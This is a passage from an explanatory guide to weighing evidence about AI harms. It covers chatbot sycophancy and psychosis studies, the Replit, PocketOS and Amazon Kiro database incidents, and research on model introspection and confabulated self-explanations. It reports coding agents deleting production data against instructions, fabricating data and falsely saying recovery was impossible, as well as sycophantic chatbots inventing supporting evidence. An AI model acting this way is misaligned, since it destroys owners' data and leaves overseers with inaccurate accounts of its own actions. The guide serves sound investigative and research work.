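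But the rerun also differed from the original conditions. It lacked ChatGPT's system prompt, its memory of other chats and everything before the 20-message window, and it used a single version of GPT-4o. The researchers mention both selection and these missing conditions as possible explanations for the gap, but their data can't separate the two. Replaying windows drawn at random could separate them, because selection couldn't explain any gap that remained.

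The same selection matters in court because families sue over the conversations that went most wrong. A family therefore couldn't treat its log as typical of the model. But if OpenAI replayed the conversation and got milder replies, that wouldn't show that the original was highly unusual, since the replay might lack the memory and instructions that shaped the original replies.

### A rational user can spiral too

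Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to study causation. A simulated user starts out thinking a claim has a 50% chance of being true. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent evidence.

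The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each reply in favour of the false answer multiplies her odds on that answer by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4). Once she has seen 12 more replies for the false answer than against it, she is over 99% sure of it, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral.

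In a test of 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but half of the users ended up in one when the chatbot was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that flattered in a tenth of its replies produced significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

Banning false statements reduced the problem but didn't end it. In this model, at least one of the two true facts supports the false answer 64% of the time, so a chatbot that can choose which fact to share can support a mistaken user much more often than one that picks at random, which would do so 40% of the time. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped, but she remained vulnerable to a chatbot that flattered her in up to half of its replies. She tended to notice more frequent flattery.

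The simulation is good evidence that sycophancy can produce a spiral in somebody who is neither ill nor careless, so illness isn't the only possible explanation. But it contains no human data, so it can't show that this happened to Brooks or Torres, or how often it happens. Chandra and colleagues chose the settings to be plausible and acknowledge that a user who starts out more confident of the truth spirals less often. They also suggest that real people could resist no better than an ideal reasoner. That seems too strong, because their simulated user learns only from the chatbot, while a real person can ask a friend or be too stubborn to listen.

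### What trials can and can't detect

Random assignment is the best protection against prior illness and reverse causation, because it makes the groups alike before the exposure begins. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with almost 1,000 adults, published in 2025, and found that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but participants largely chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the link between heavy use and loneliness could run in either direction. The trial also couldn't compare use with no use, because everyone in it used a chatbot.

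A trial published the same year by researchers at Dartmouth College did include people without a chatbot. The researchers gave some of the 210 participants Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and their symptoms of depression and anxiety improved more than those of people on a waiting list. Because the trial tested a specialised product under supervision, it is weak evidence about the effects of months of unsupervised conversation with ChatGPT.

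Trials this small cannot measure effects on suicide. At the average suicide rate, only about one in 150 trials that each followed 1,000 people for four weeks would record a suicide. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate, researchers would need to follow more than half a million people for a year. They would also need to include people at high risk, whom trials usually exclude for good ethical reasons. Trials can still measure earlier steps, such as whether flattering replies make people more certain of a false belief.

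### Evidence from patients

Case reports include a diagnosis by someone who examined the patient, which lawsuits and news stories often lack. Their conclusions tend to be modest. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians had excerpts of the conversation and still judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the existing evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

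In the best-known study of clinical records, researchers in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients, and the researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The most common possible harms were delusions, in 11 patients, and suicidality or self-harm, in six. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

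Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, the same figure as OpenAI's estimate of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The match is a coincidence, because OpenAI's system scanned conversations, while the Danish researchers depended on staff who weren't told to ask about chatbots and recorded only what came up. So the true number of affected patients could be much higher. But the 38 may include people whom a chatbot didn't harm, because the researchers counted any note compatible with harm, even if the chatbot was only the subject of a delusion.

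Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, accepts that it doesn't document a direct causal relationship. He also argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and to urge caution. These positions are consistent, because a doctor can reasonably warn a patient about a risk that is only plausible when the warning itself does little harm. A court needs to find that a company probably caused the harm before ordering it to pay.

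A larger body of health records may soon help researchers judge whether chatbots contribute to psychosis. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, reviewed records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to estimate how common AI psychosis is, who develops it and what part chatbots play. These aims are mainly descriptive, and even a precise prevalence wouldn't give the relative risk of psychosis among chatbot users. To estimate that risk, researchers could run a case-control study comparing the earlier chatbot use of people with a first psychosis to that of similar people without one. They would need chat logs from before the first symptoms, because patients and relatives who already suspect the chatbot will remember its use differently.

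## Checking a viral report that an agent destroyed data

A deleted database is easier to investigate than a psychosis or a suicide, because the company can look up the command that removed the data and an engineer can often run it again on a copy. But the public seldom sees those records. In the best-known case, in July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, whose platform builds software from typed instructions, deleted a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. The public learned of the deletion from Lemkin's posts.

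### What happened at Replit

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. He was trying "vibe coding", or describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) uses his posts to show how his mood changed. At first he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, and he didn't mind $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days. According to The Stack, Replit's agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

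On July 17, his eighth day, Lemkin complained that the agent kept "creating fake data, fake reports" to cover up bugs, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The next day he announced that it had deleted his production database, the one that holds an app's live data. He wrote that this had happened during a code freeze, when he had told the agent to change nothing. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) embeds these posts, which are more useful than the rest of the article.

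Lemkin also posted screenshots of the agent's replies. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes one in which the agent wrote that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since Lemkin's last session. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the question that prompted the famous confession: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent answered yes, in almost the same words. It wrote that it had panicked and run the command "npm run db:push", that the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies were gone, and that it had destroyed months of work.

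The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit could not roll a database back. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. His embedded post reporting this is dated July 18, the same day as his announcement of the deletion. The Register dates it to July 19, perhaps because of a time zone difference.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on July 20 that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. He wrote that Replit had backups and a one-click restore, that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, and that the company had started separating development databases from production ones. He also promised a refund and, as NDTV reported, a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Replit doesn't appear to have published one. Masad's reply is strong evidence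 of the deletion because admitting it hurt his company, but he wrote it before the promised investigation and didn't say which command the agent ran or how many records it deleted.

A genuine screenshot establishes that the agent wrote certain words, not that the words are true. The table keeps these apart.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from the production database | Confirmed by the company | Masad's post of July 20 |
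| Replit had backups and a way to restore the project | Confirmed by the company | The same post, and Lemkin's successful rollback |
| The agent first suggested that something else had cleared the data | Shown only in a screenshot | Masad's reply doesn't mention it |
| The agent admitted breaking a code freeze | Shown only in a screenshot | Masad acknowledged complaints about code freezes in general |
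| "npm run db:push" emptied the database | Asserted only by the agent | Lemkin posted the agent's description, not the command's output |
| 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies were lost | Asserted only by the agent | SaaStr later repeated the figures without describing a count of its own |
| The agent acted because it panicked | Asserted only by the agent | Weak evidence, since a model may have no access to the causes of its actions |
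| Rollback was impossible and every version was gone | Later found false | Lemkin restored the database |

Most articles missed a problem with the claim about the command. By the agent's own account, it ran the command after it saw that the database looked empty. If that is right, either something had emptied the database earlier or the agent had mistaken an error for missing data. Developers normally use a command with this name to make a database's structure match the program's code, which can destroy data but doesn't always. Masad's confirmation would be true whichever command the agent ran, so the public still doesn't know how the data disappeared.

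SaaStr's later account repeats the agent's explanation that it "panicked" at empty results and then ran destructive commands. A reader who starts with that account could mistake the explanation for Lemkin's independent finding. The account is more valuable for SaaStr's admission that it had never realised the preview and live versions of its app used the same database.

Accounts of the recovery also differ. Lemkin credited the rollback feature, Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually, and Fast Company reported that Replit was able to recover it, in a passage reproduced in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. All three could describe Lemkin using Replit's restore function. None gives the number of records before the deletion and after the recovery, which would show whether he got everything back.

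### How the story changed

Lemkin almost immediately corrected the most alarming claim, that the deletion could not be rolled back, but many later articles repeated it. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* describes him as having "no ability to roll back the changes", then a few lines later reports Masad's statement that Replit had backups. The summary in Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company’s Entire Database and Lies About it*, labelled "drafted with AI from the article text", also says there was no rollback option. The OECD's catalogue goes slightly further and describes the loss as "permanent".

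The phrase "months of work" also came from the agent. Lemkin was only on the ninth day of his experiment. He may have collected the business contacts earlier, but neither his posts nor SaaStr's account mentions months of work on the database. 80 Level still reported as fact that he had spent months on it.

Some writers exaggerated what the agent had deleted. The screenshots concern a database, but Dhaka Stream, crediting PCMag, quotes the confession as "I deleted the entire codebase without permission". A codebase is the program itself, not the data it uses. Readers are least likely to suspect this error because it is inside a quotation.

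It is harder to tell what the phrase "eleven times in ALL CAPS" refers to. According to The Register, Lemkin used it in a LinkedIn video in which he also described a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created. He said he had told it eleven times "not to do this", which in that context most naturally refers to inventing people. Leo's Lightbulbs, a newsletter, turned this into eleven "don't touch prod" commands. SaaStr's account also attaches the eleven warnings to the code freeze. Lemkin runs SaaStr, so its account would normally be reliable on this point, but it switches between "our" app and "his executive database", as if somebody had assembled part of it from outside articles. The video is the best source for checking what he meant.

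The role of the 4,000 invented people also changed in the retelling. Gil's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* dates them to the fourth day, before the deletion, and Lemkin also complained about fake data before he reported the deletion. The agent therefore can't have invented them to hide the damage, as Leo's Lightbulbs claims. The agent's first reply would be better evidence of a cover-up, since it suggested that something else had cleared the data. But that could also have been an honest wrong guess.

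Several writers also treated the agent's replies as a record of its actions. LatestLY, for example, reports that the agent "confirmed" it ran the command. It is the same mistake to call the screenshots "logs", because Lemkin published no action log.

All these changes made the incident sound worse. The word "production" was also somewhat exaggerated. The Stack argued that it was a grand term for a quickly built pet project, and SaaStr describes an app it was still building. A reader of the headlines could easily imagine that a company had lost the data it ran on.

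### Tracing a report to its evidence

1. Find the first post and read the whole thread. Save it with its times and time zone. Embedded posts often break off in the middle, so open the original if it still exists. Lemkin's own thread contained the correction that later writers missed.

2. Ask the owner for the command and its output. The request should cover the exact text, the time, the result that the system returned, and a count of records before and after. If the owner sends a screenshot of the agent describing a command, ask again.

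3. Establish what permissions the agent held. Find out which password or access token it used, what that token allowed, and whether software enforced the owner's rules or the owner had only typed them. Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction in a chat, and he concluded on July 20 that apps like Replit offered no way to enforce one. The agent could therefore break the freeze without getting past any technical barrier.

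4. Seek the vendor's account, meaning that of the company that sold the agent or hosted the data. Write down exactly which facts it confirms, and whether it had finished investigating. An apology for "the incident" doesn't confirm every detail that the customer posted. Check the product's documentation as well, in the version that applied at the time. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Replit's current pages describe scheduled backups and a restore that users confirm by typing a word, but those pages can't establish what Lemkin had available in 2025.

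5. Count independent sources, one claim at a time. For each article, note where the writer got the claim, and go back until the trail ends at somebody who saw the event or holds a record of it. SFist (2025) cites PCMag, which cites Lemkin's screenshots. Dhaka Stream cites PCMag too. Twenty articles that all lead to one post are one source. In the Replit case, the deletion has two sources, Lemkin and the company. The figure of 1,206 executives has one, the agent, however many newspapers printed it.

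6. Look for corrections. Search again after a few days for the name of the company together with words such as "recovered", "restored" and "update". Data recovery can take longer than the news cycle, and most outlets that reported the loss never report the recovery.

### PocketOS

Unlike Lemkin's screenshots, Jer Crane's post about the deletion at PocketOS, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, includes the deletion command, with the token removed. The command calls Railway's API, the interface through which programs send instructions to the hosting company, to delete one storage volume.

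*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, is a second source for the deletion. It confirms that the API accepted the request and deleted the volume at once, although a customer who did the same thing in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. This confirmation is credible because Railway was in a position to check what happened and the admission was embarrassing. The account also shows the same command, but that alone would prove little because Railway could have copied it from Crane.

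There is still only one source for why the agent deleted the database. Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to do so and that it thought deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway would have received the agent's call to delete the database but not the conversation that led to it, so this part probably comes from Crane's post, which relies heavily on the agent's written confession. For that reason, The Verge warned readers in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* to take some details "with a grain of salt". Cursor, which should have the best record of the steps before the call, doesn't appear to have published an account.

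Crane and Railway agree that the agent's token could delete production data without confirmation. Crane says he created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could do more. He also claims that Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, down to a single project, but concedes that the company didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's documentation from before April 24, the day of the deletion, would show whether narrower tokens were available.

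Their accounts of the backups also differ because they were writing at different times. Crane published his post a little over 30 hours after the deletion. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup, his customers couldn't find their recent reservations, and Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. The reports of three months of lost data were therefore accurate that weekend but soon out of date. Tom's Hardware ran a second article about the recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry dated April 27, lists the deletion of all backups and "significant data loss".

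Crane's post also seems inconsistent. He quotes a reply from Railway's chief executive to his first public message, then later complains that the chief executive has not responded publicly, though he may have meant a fuller response. He also lists earlier incidents involving Cursor, but several come from other users' complaints, and each would need its own check.

### Amazon and Kiro

The report about Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, came from a newspaper rather than a viral post. In early 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported a 13-hour interruption in mid-December to a system run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Four unnamed people said engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Nobody reported that customers lost data, so this case doesn't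 belong in a list of destroyed databases.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The company confirmed an interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. The newspaper had already printed Amazon's "user error" defence. It had also reported that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access, which fits that report. Amazon also accepted that AI tools were involved, though it told the newspaper this was a "coincidence".

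Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. A misconfigured role explains how an engineer or an agent could delete an environment, but not why Kiro would do so. In its rebuttal, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro issued the deletion, and it didn't say how long the interruption lasted. Someone checking the report could ask Amazon whether Kiro sent the command and whether a person approved that particular step. Amazon's internal postmortem probably answers both questions.

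The second event remains partly unresolved. Three employees told the newspaper that it involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. If so, the incident was real, but the newspaper attributed it to the wrong part of the company.

It is unclear how many independent sources the newspaper has for what Kiro did. Its four people may be four witnesses, or they may all have read the same postmortem, which would make them one source. Slashdot's *Was an Amazon Service Taken Down By Its AI Coding Bot?* credits the Financial Times' text to Reuters, so a careless reader would count one investigation as two. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* states without qualification that Amazon's AI tools caused two AWS outages, which is disputed.

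People soon confused this outage with a separate set in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site failed several times. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes outages at both the shopping site and AWS to poorly reviewed AI-generated code. Amazon denied this, saying that AWS was not involved, that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI.

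That denial also has limits, because Amazon was describing outages from a single week. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document, and the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody removed the reference before the meeting Amazon had prepared the document for. Amazon's denial and the earlier version could both be correct, since they cover different periods.

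A dated copy of a company's statement is worth saving because the wording may change. Fortune quoted Amazon as blaming advice that "an agent" had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, while Amazon's page attributes the advice to "an AI tool". Either Fortune misquoted the statement or Amazon later changed it, and only a copy saved at the time would show which.

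## Weighing an agent's explanation of its own act

For both the Replit and the PocketOS deletions, the only public source for why the agent acted is text it wrote afterwards. A language model can write "I panicked" without the memory of panicking that we would assume in an employee who said it, so an assessor needs to know where the words come from before relying on them.

### How a model comes to write "I panicked"

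Suppose an agent has emptied a database and the owner types "Why did you delete my data?" The reply comes about as follows:

1. The app assembles the model's input, called its context, from the system prompt, the session so far and the new question. In a long session, the app may already have cut or summarised the oldest parts.
2. The model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.
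3. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the context. The model repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

A model's training determines which replies are likely. Developers train it on a large amount of human writing, then adjust it to answer helpfully and politely. When people admit to a disaster in writing, they usually give a reason, and panic is a common one. "I panicked" is therefore a likely reply even if nothing in the model resembled panic when it issued the command. An accusing question makes some replies even more likely. The Replit agent's confession, for example, echoed the wording of Lemkin's question.

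While writing the reply, the model can draw on the text in its context. If the command and its result are still there, it can describe them correctly, as an outsider could by reading the same text. The model can also use some of the numbers, called activations, that it calculated while processing earlier tokens, which the software stores to avoid repeating the work. These include numbers from when the model was choosing the command, so they may carry information that never appeared as text.

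But the stored computations don't mark any one influence as the reason for the command, and if the app cuts a passage from the context, the numbers for that passage are lost too. They also don't record the random choice of tokens. If the model gave the destructive command a 3% probability and the software happened to pick it, chance is part of the true explanation. People rarely cite chance when they explain their actions, so the model's reply will usually give a reason instead.

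Models also invent personal experiences when a user asks for them. In *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026), a user described something they had lived through and asked the model to share a similar experience. A reasoning model made up a past, such as volunteer work on a crisis line, in about 40% of its turns. The rate was still 22% when the system prompt described a plain assistant. The inventions appeared in the reasoning trace about as often as in the reply, so reading the trace would not have revealed that they were made up.

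### What people do when asked why

Psychologists found a similar problem in people long before chatbots. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by were asked to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. When the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all of them denied it.

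In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words meant to prompt particular answers to later questions. The pair "ocean" and "moon", for example, was meant to make them name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had named Tide, students gave reasons such as that it was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although they could recall them.

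Nisbett and Wilson also cite an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and within about 45 seconds they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third credited his hint, even after persistent questioning. He had shown some people a useless hint first, and all of them credited it and denied that the real one had helped.

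Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain their behaviour work out what would plausibly cause it, rather than remembering what moved them. The best evidence comes from observers who only read a description of an experiment. Their guesses about what would influence people closely matched the participants' mistaken reports. If the participants had private knowledge of their reasons, their reports should have been more accurate than the observers' guesses.

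Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Other psychologists criticised the statistics, and a reanalysis of one study found that people did have some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people's explanations to be right when the true cause was also the plausible one.

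The choice-blindness experiments asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. In the first, published in 2005, Swedish researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then gave them the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, he used sleight of hand to give them the other one. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

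Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the wording of the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices. They found very few differences, so a listener couldn't have told the two kinds of explanation apart by how they sounded. The people weren't lying. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, argue that when people fail to know themselves, it is more often because much of the mind is inaccessible to them than because they block out unwelcome thoughts.

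The experiments on human confabulation suggest two ways to check whether a model is confabulating, though they don't prove that models do. An assessor can test whether an outsider with the same information gives the same explanation, and whether the model explains an act that never happened as readily as a real one.

### How a model adds, and how it describes adding

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a clear example of a model misdescribing how it reached an answer. They traced the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. One group of activations estimated the rough size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

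The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and separately learned to add through training for correct predictions. The tracing is approximate and may have missed other steps, because the researchers worked partly with a simplified substitute for the model. But they found no sign of the school method. The model's explanation would be a good one if a pupil had given it, and nothing in its wording shows that it is false.

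### Tests of whether models can report their own states

Other experiments have had more favourable results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models did this better than other models trained on records of the same behaviour, which Binder and colleagues took as a sign of private self-knowledge. Song and colleagues later argued instead that models are good at predicting any similar model, and found no further advantage when a model predicted itself.

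In 2025, Plunkett and colleagues tested something closer to explaining a decision. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights, which set how much each feature of an option counted. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Since the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from what people usually prefer.

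Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested whether models notice a change to their activations. He recorded the activation pattern associated with a word, such as "dust". He then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", and added the pattern to its activations in half of the trials. In each trial, he asked whether the model detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then named it correctly.

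Even at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, the most successful model, succeeded only about 20% of the time. That rate is hard to dismiss as guessing, because the publicly released models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The explanation given beforehand also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one, but only two of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that it had noticed the word.

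Another of Lindsey's experiments is more useful for judging confessions because it concerns a past act. He asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called it an accident. When he had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the forced answer, the model more often said it had meant the word. Adding the pattern after the answer did not have this effect.

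This is good evidence that a model can use stored computations when it judges whether an earlier output was deliberate. But in the same reply where the model accepted the word as deliberate, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

### Replications and rebuttals in 2026

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with 821 words on two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of the coherent trials, but it named the right word in at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual without identifying it, and then fill in a common, concrete word.

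If confessions work in a similar way, a model might detect that its earlier output was unusual and then give a stock reason for it, with "I panicked" as the equivalent of "apple". Nobody has shown this for an agent's confession, but the possibility is a reason to judge the admission and the stated motive separately.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt even the detection. They added trials that left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with some subject. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. Singh and colleagues argue that the injection test can't establish introspection, because a model that merely reacts to anything odd would also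 pass. They don't conclude that models lack introspection.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that models were better at detecting changes to their own computations than their ordinary answers suggest. The researchers altered only the stored computations from an earlier turn and removed the change before asking about it. When asked a plain question, their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%. Adding a document that explained how a model might detect such a change raised that probability to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. But the same document reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

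An assessor can't know in advance which wording gets the best answer from a particular model. All of these injection tests also concern a single planted word, and don't test whether a model can explain why it chose one command over another after hours of work.

Models have predicted their own behaviour poorly when asked directly. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers asked models how they would behave in various situations and compared the answers with what the models did. The correlation was +0.04, which is close to zero, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. When the researchers asked about AI assistants in general instead, most of the understatement disappeared and the correlation rose to +0.16. The models' correct answers therefore seem to come mainly from knowledge about AI assistants in general, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants knew little about themselves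 that an observer couldn't have guessed.

Models can also err in the other direction and admit to things that aren't true. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked models about hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of cases, and untrained Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%. A confession's value as evidence therefore depends a great deal on which model wrote it.

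### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to train models to give more honest self-reports. According to a summary of this 2025 work in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model writes its normal answer and then a separate confession. OpenAI rewards the confession for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the task. If it did, a model that admitted cheating could lose the task reward, so training would favour hiding the cheating.

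According to the same summary, the method achieved a low false negative rate, meaning the models seldom failed to report misbehaviour. An investigator also needs the false positive rate, which is how often the models confess to misbehaviour that didn't occur. A model that confessed after every answer would have a false negative rate of zero, but its confessions wouldn't help an investigator tell which answers involved misbehaviour.

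Another method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, trained models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions. The models also became more likely to admit hidden objectives in tests designed to make them conceal them. This is encouraging because developers can't train a model on every kind of misconduct. But both methods are better suited to reporting what a model did than to explaining why, because trainers can check a confession of a broken rule against the transcript but usually have no independent record of the reason.

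Developers have trained some models to give a report separate from their answers to users, and have tested those reports for honesty. An assessor should find out whether the developer trained the particular model this way. The Replit agent's confession was very different from such a report because it was an answer to an angry customer.

### Are self-explanations always confabulations?

Models can sometimes report accurately on themselves, so the evidence doesn't support the claim, made by some critics of viral confessions, that a model's explanation of itself is always made up. The models in Plunkett and colleagues' test reported random weights that they couldn't have guessed, and Opus 4.1 sometimes used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write a word. Singh and colleagues point out that in reports like those in Plunkett's test, a model could be drawing on stored knowledge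 about itself rather than monitoring itself as it works. An investigator can use an accurate report in either case, though the difference matters for a theory of introspection.

An agent's explanation can also be right without introspection. If an error message led the agent to delete a database and the message is still in the context, the agent may identify it as the cause by rereading the context. An engineer could do the same, but the agent's answer might save hours of searching.

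It helps to divide a confession into separate claims, because the model's basis for each is different. The sentences in this table are invented.

| Claim in the confession | What the model could base it on | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the delete command." | The command, if it is still in the context | The action log |
| "You had told me to change nothing." | The owner's message | The chat log |
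| "I assumed it was the test database." | An earlier message that states the assumption, or else a guess | Text written before the command; a replay with the mistake corrected |
| "I panicked." | Common human explanations; possibly traces in the stored computations | No outside record exists, but a false accusation can show whether the phrase appears anyway |
| "The data can't be recovered." | General knowledge about databases, which may not fit this one | An attempt to restore it; the hosting company |

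A confident or remorseful tone doesn't help separate true claims from false ones. The Replit agent was as definite when it wrongly said a rollback was impossible as when it admitted the deletion. Software can't yet separate them either. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on models trained to conceal something. Three of them, which use the models' activations or word probabilities, had median accuracies between 50% and 65%, where 50% is chance. A detector that read the reasoning trace reached 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose concealed beliefs were visible there. Even a perfect lie detector would miss a confabulation, because the model doesn't represent the explanation as false.

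### How to question a model after an incident

An assessor should save the original session before asking the agent anything, then ask the questions in copies of it. Each copy should use the same model version and system prompt, with the tools disconnected so that the model can't run more commands.

Questions about an agent's act should be neutral. "Why did you panic and wipe our data?" assumes both the act and the motive. A better request is "List the commands run since 14:00 and the result of each. Quote the line that supports each statement, and write 'not shown' where there is none." The assessor can then ask what in the earlier text might have led to the command. These questions make the model's claims easier to check, though they don't give it access to its motives.

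An assessor should ask for the explanation many times, using a fresh copy of the agent each time, because a model that has already given one explanation is likely to repeat it. Suppose 14 of 20 replies cite a misleading error message and six cite panic. The 95% confidence interval for the share citing the error message is then about 48% to 85%. With 70 of 100 replies, it would be about 60% to 78%. If the explanations vary widely, the assessor shouldn't quote a single one as the agent's reason.

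Agreement among the replies is weaker evidence than it seems. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and generated three more answers to each. All three extra answers agreed with the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The study is small, but it shows that a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

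As with a chat log, the assessor should set the categories before reading the replies. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) sorted answers into confession, no confession and other, and counted refusals to judge as "other". For an incident, an assessor could add a separate code for each motive that appears.

An assessor can check an agent's explanation by giving the same transcript to a different company's model, which has none of the original model's activations. The transcript attributes the act to "the agent", and the assessor asks why the agent did it. If the outside model also answers "panic", the original model could have produced its explanation from the text and general knowledge alone. If only the original model mentions a particular configuration file, and the action log shows that the file mattered, its answer deserves more attention. The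 original model could still just be better at interpreting transcripts, so several outside models make a fairer comparison than one.

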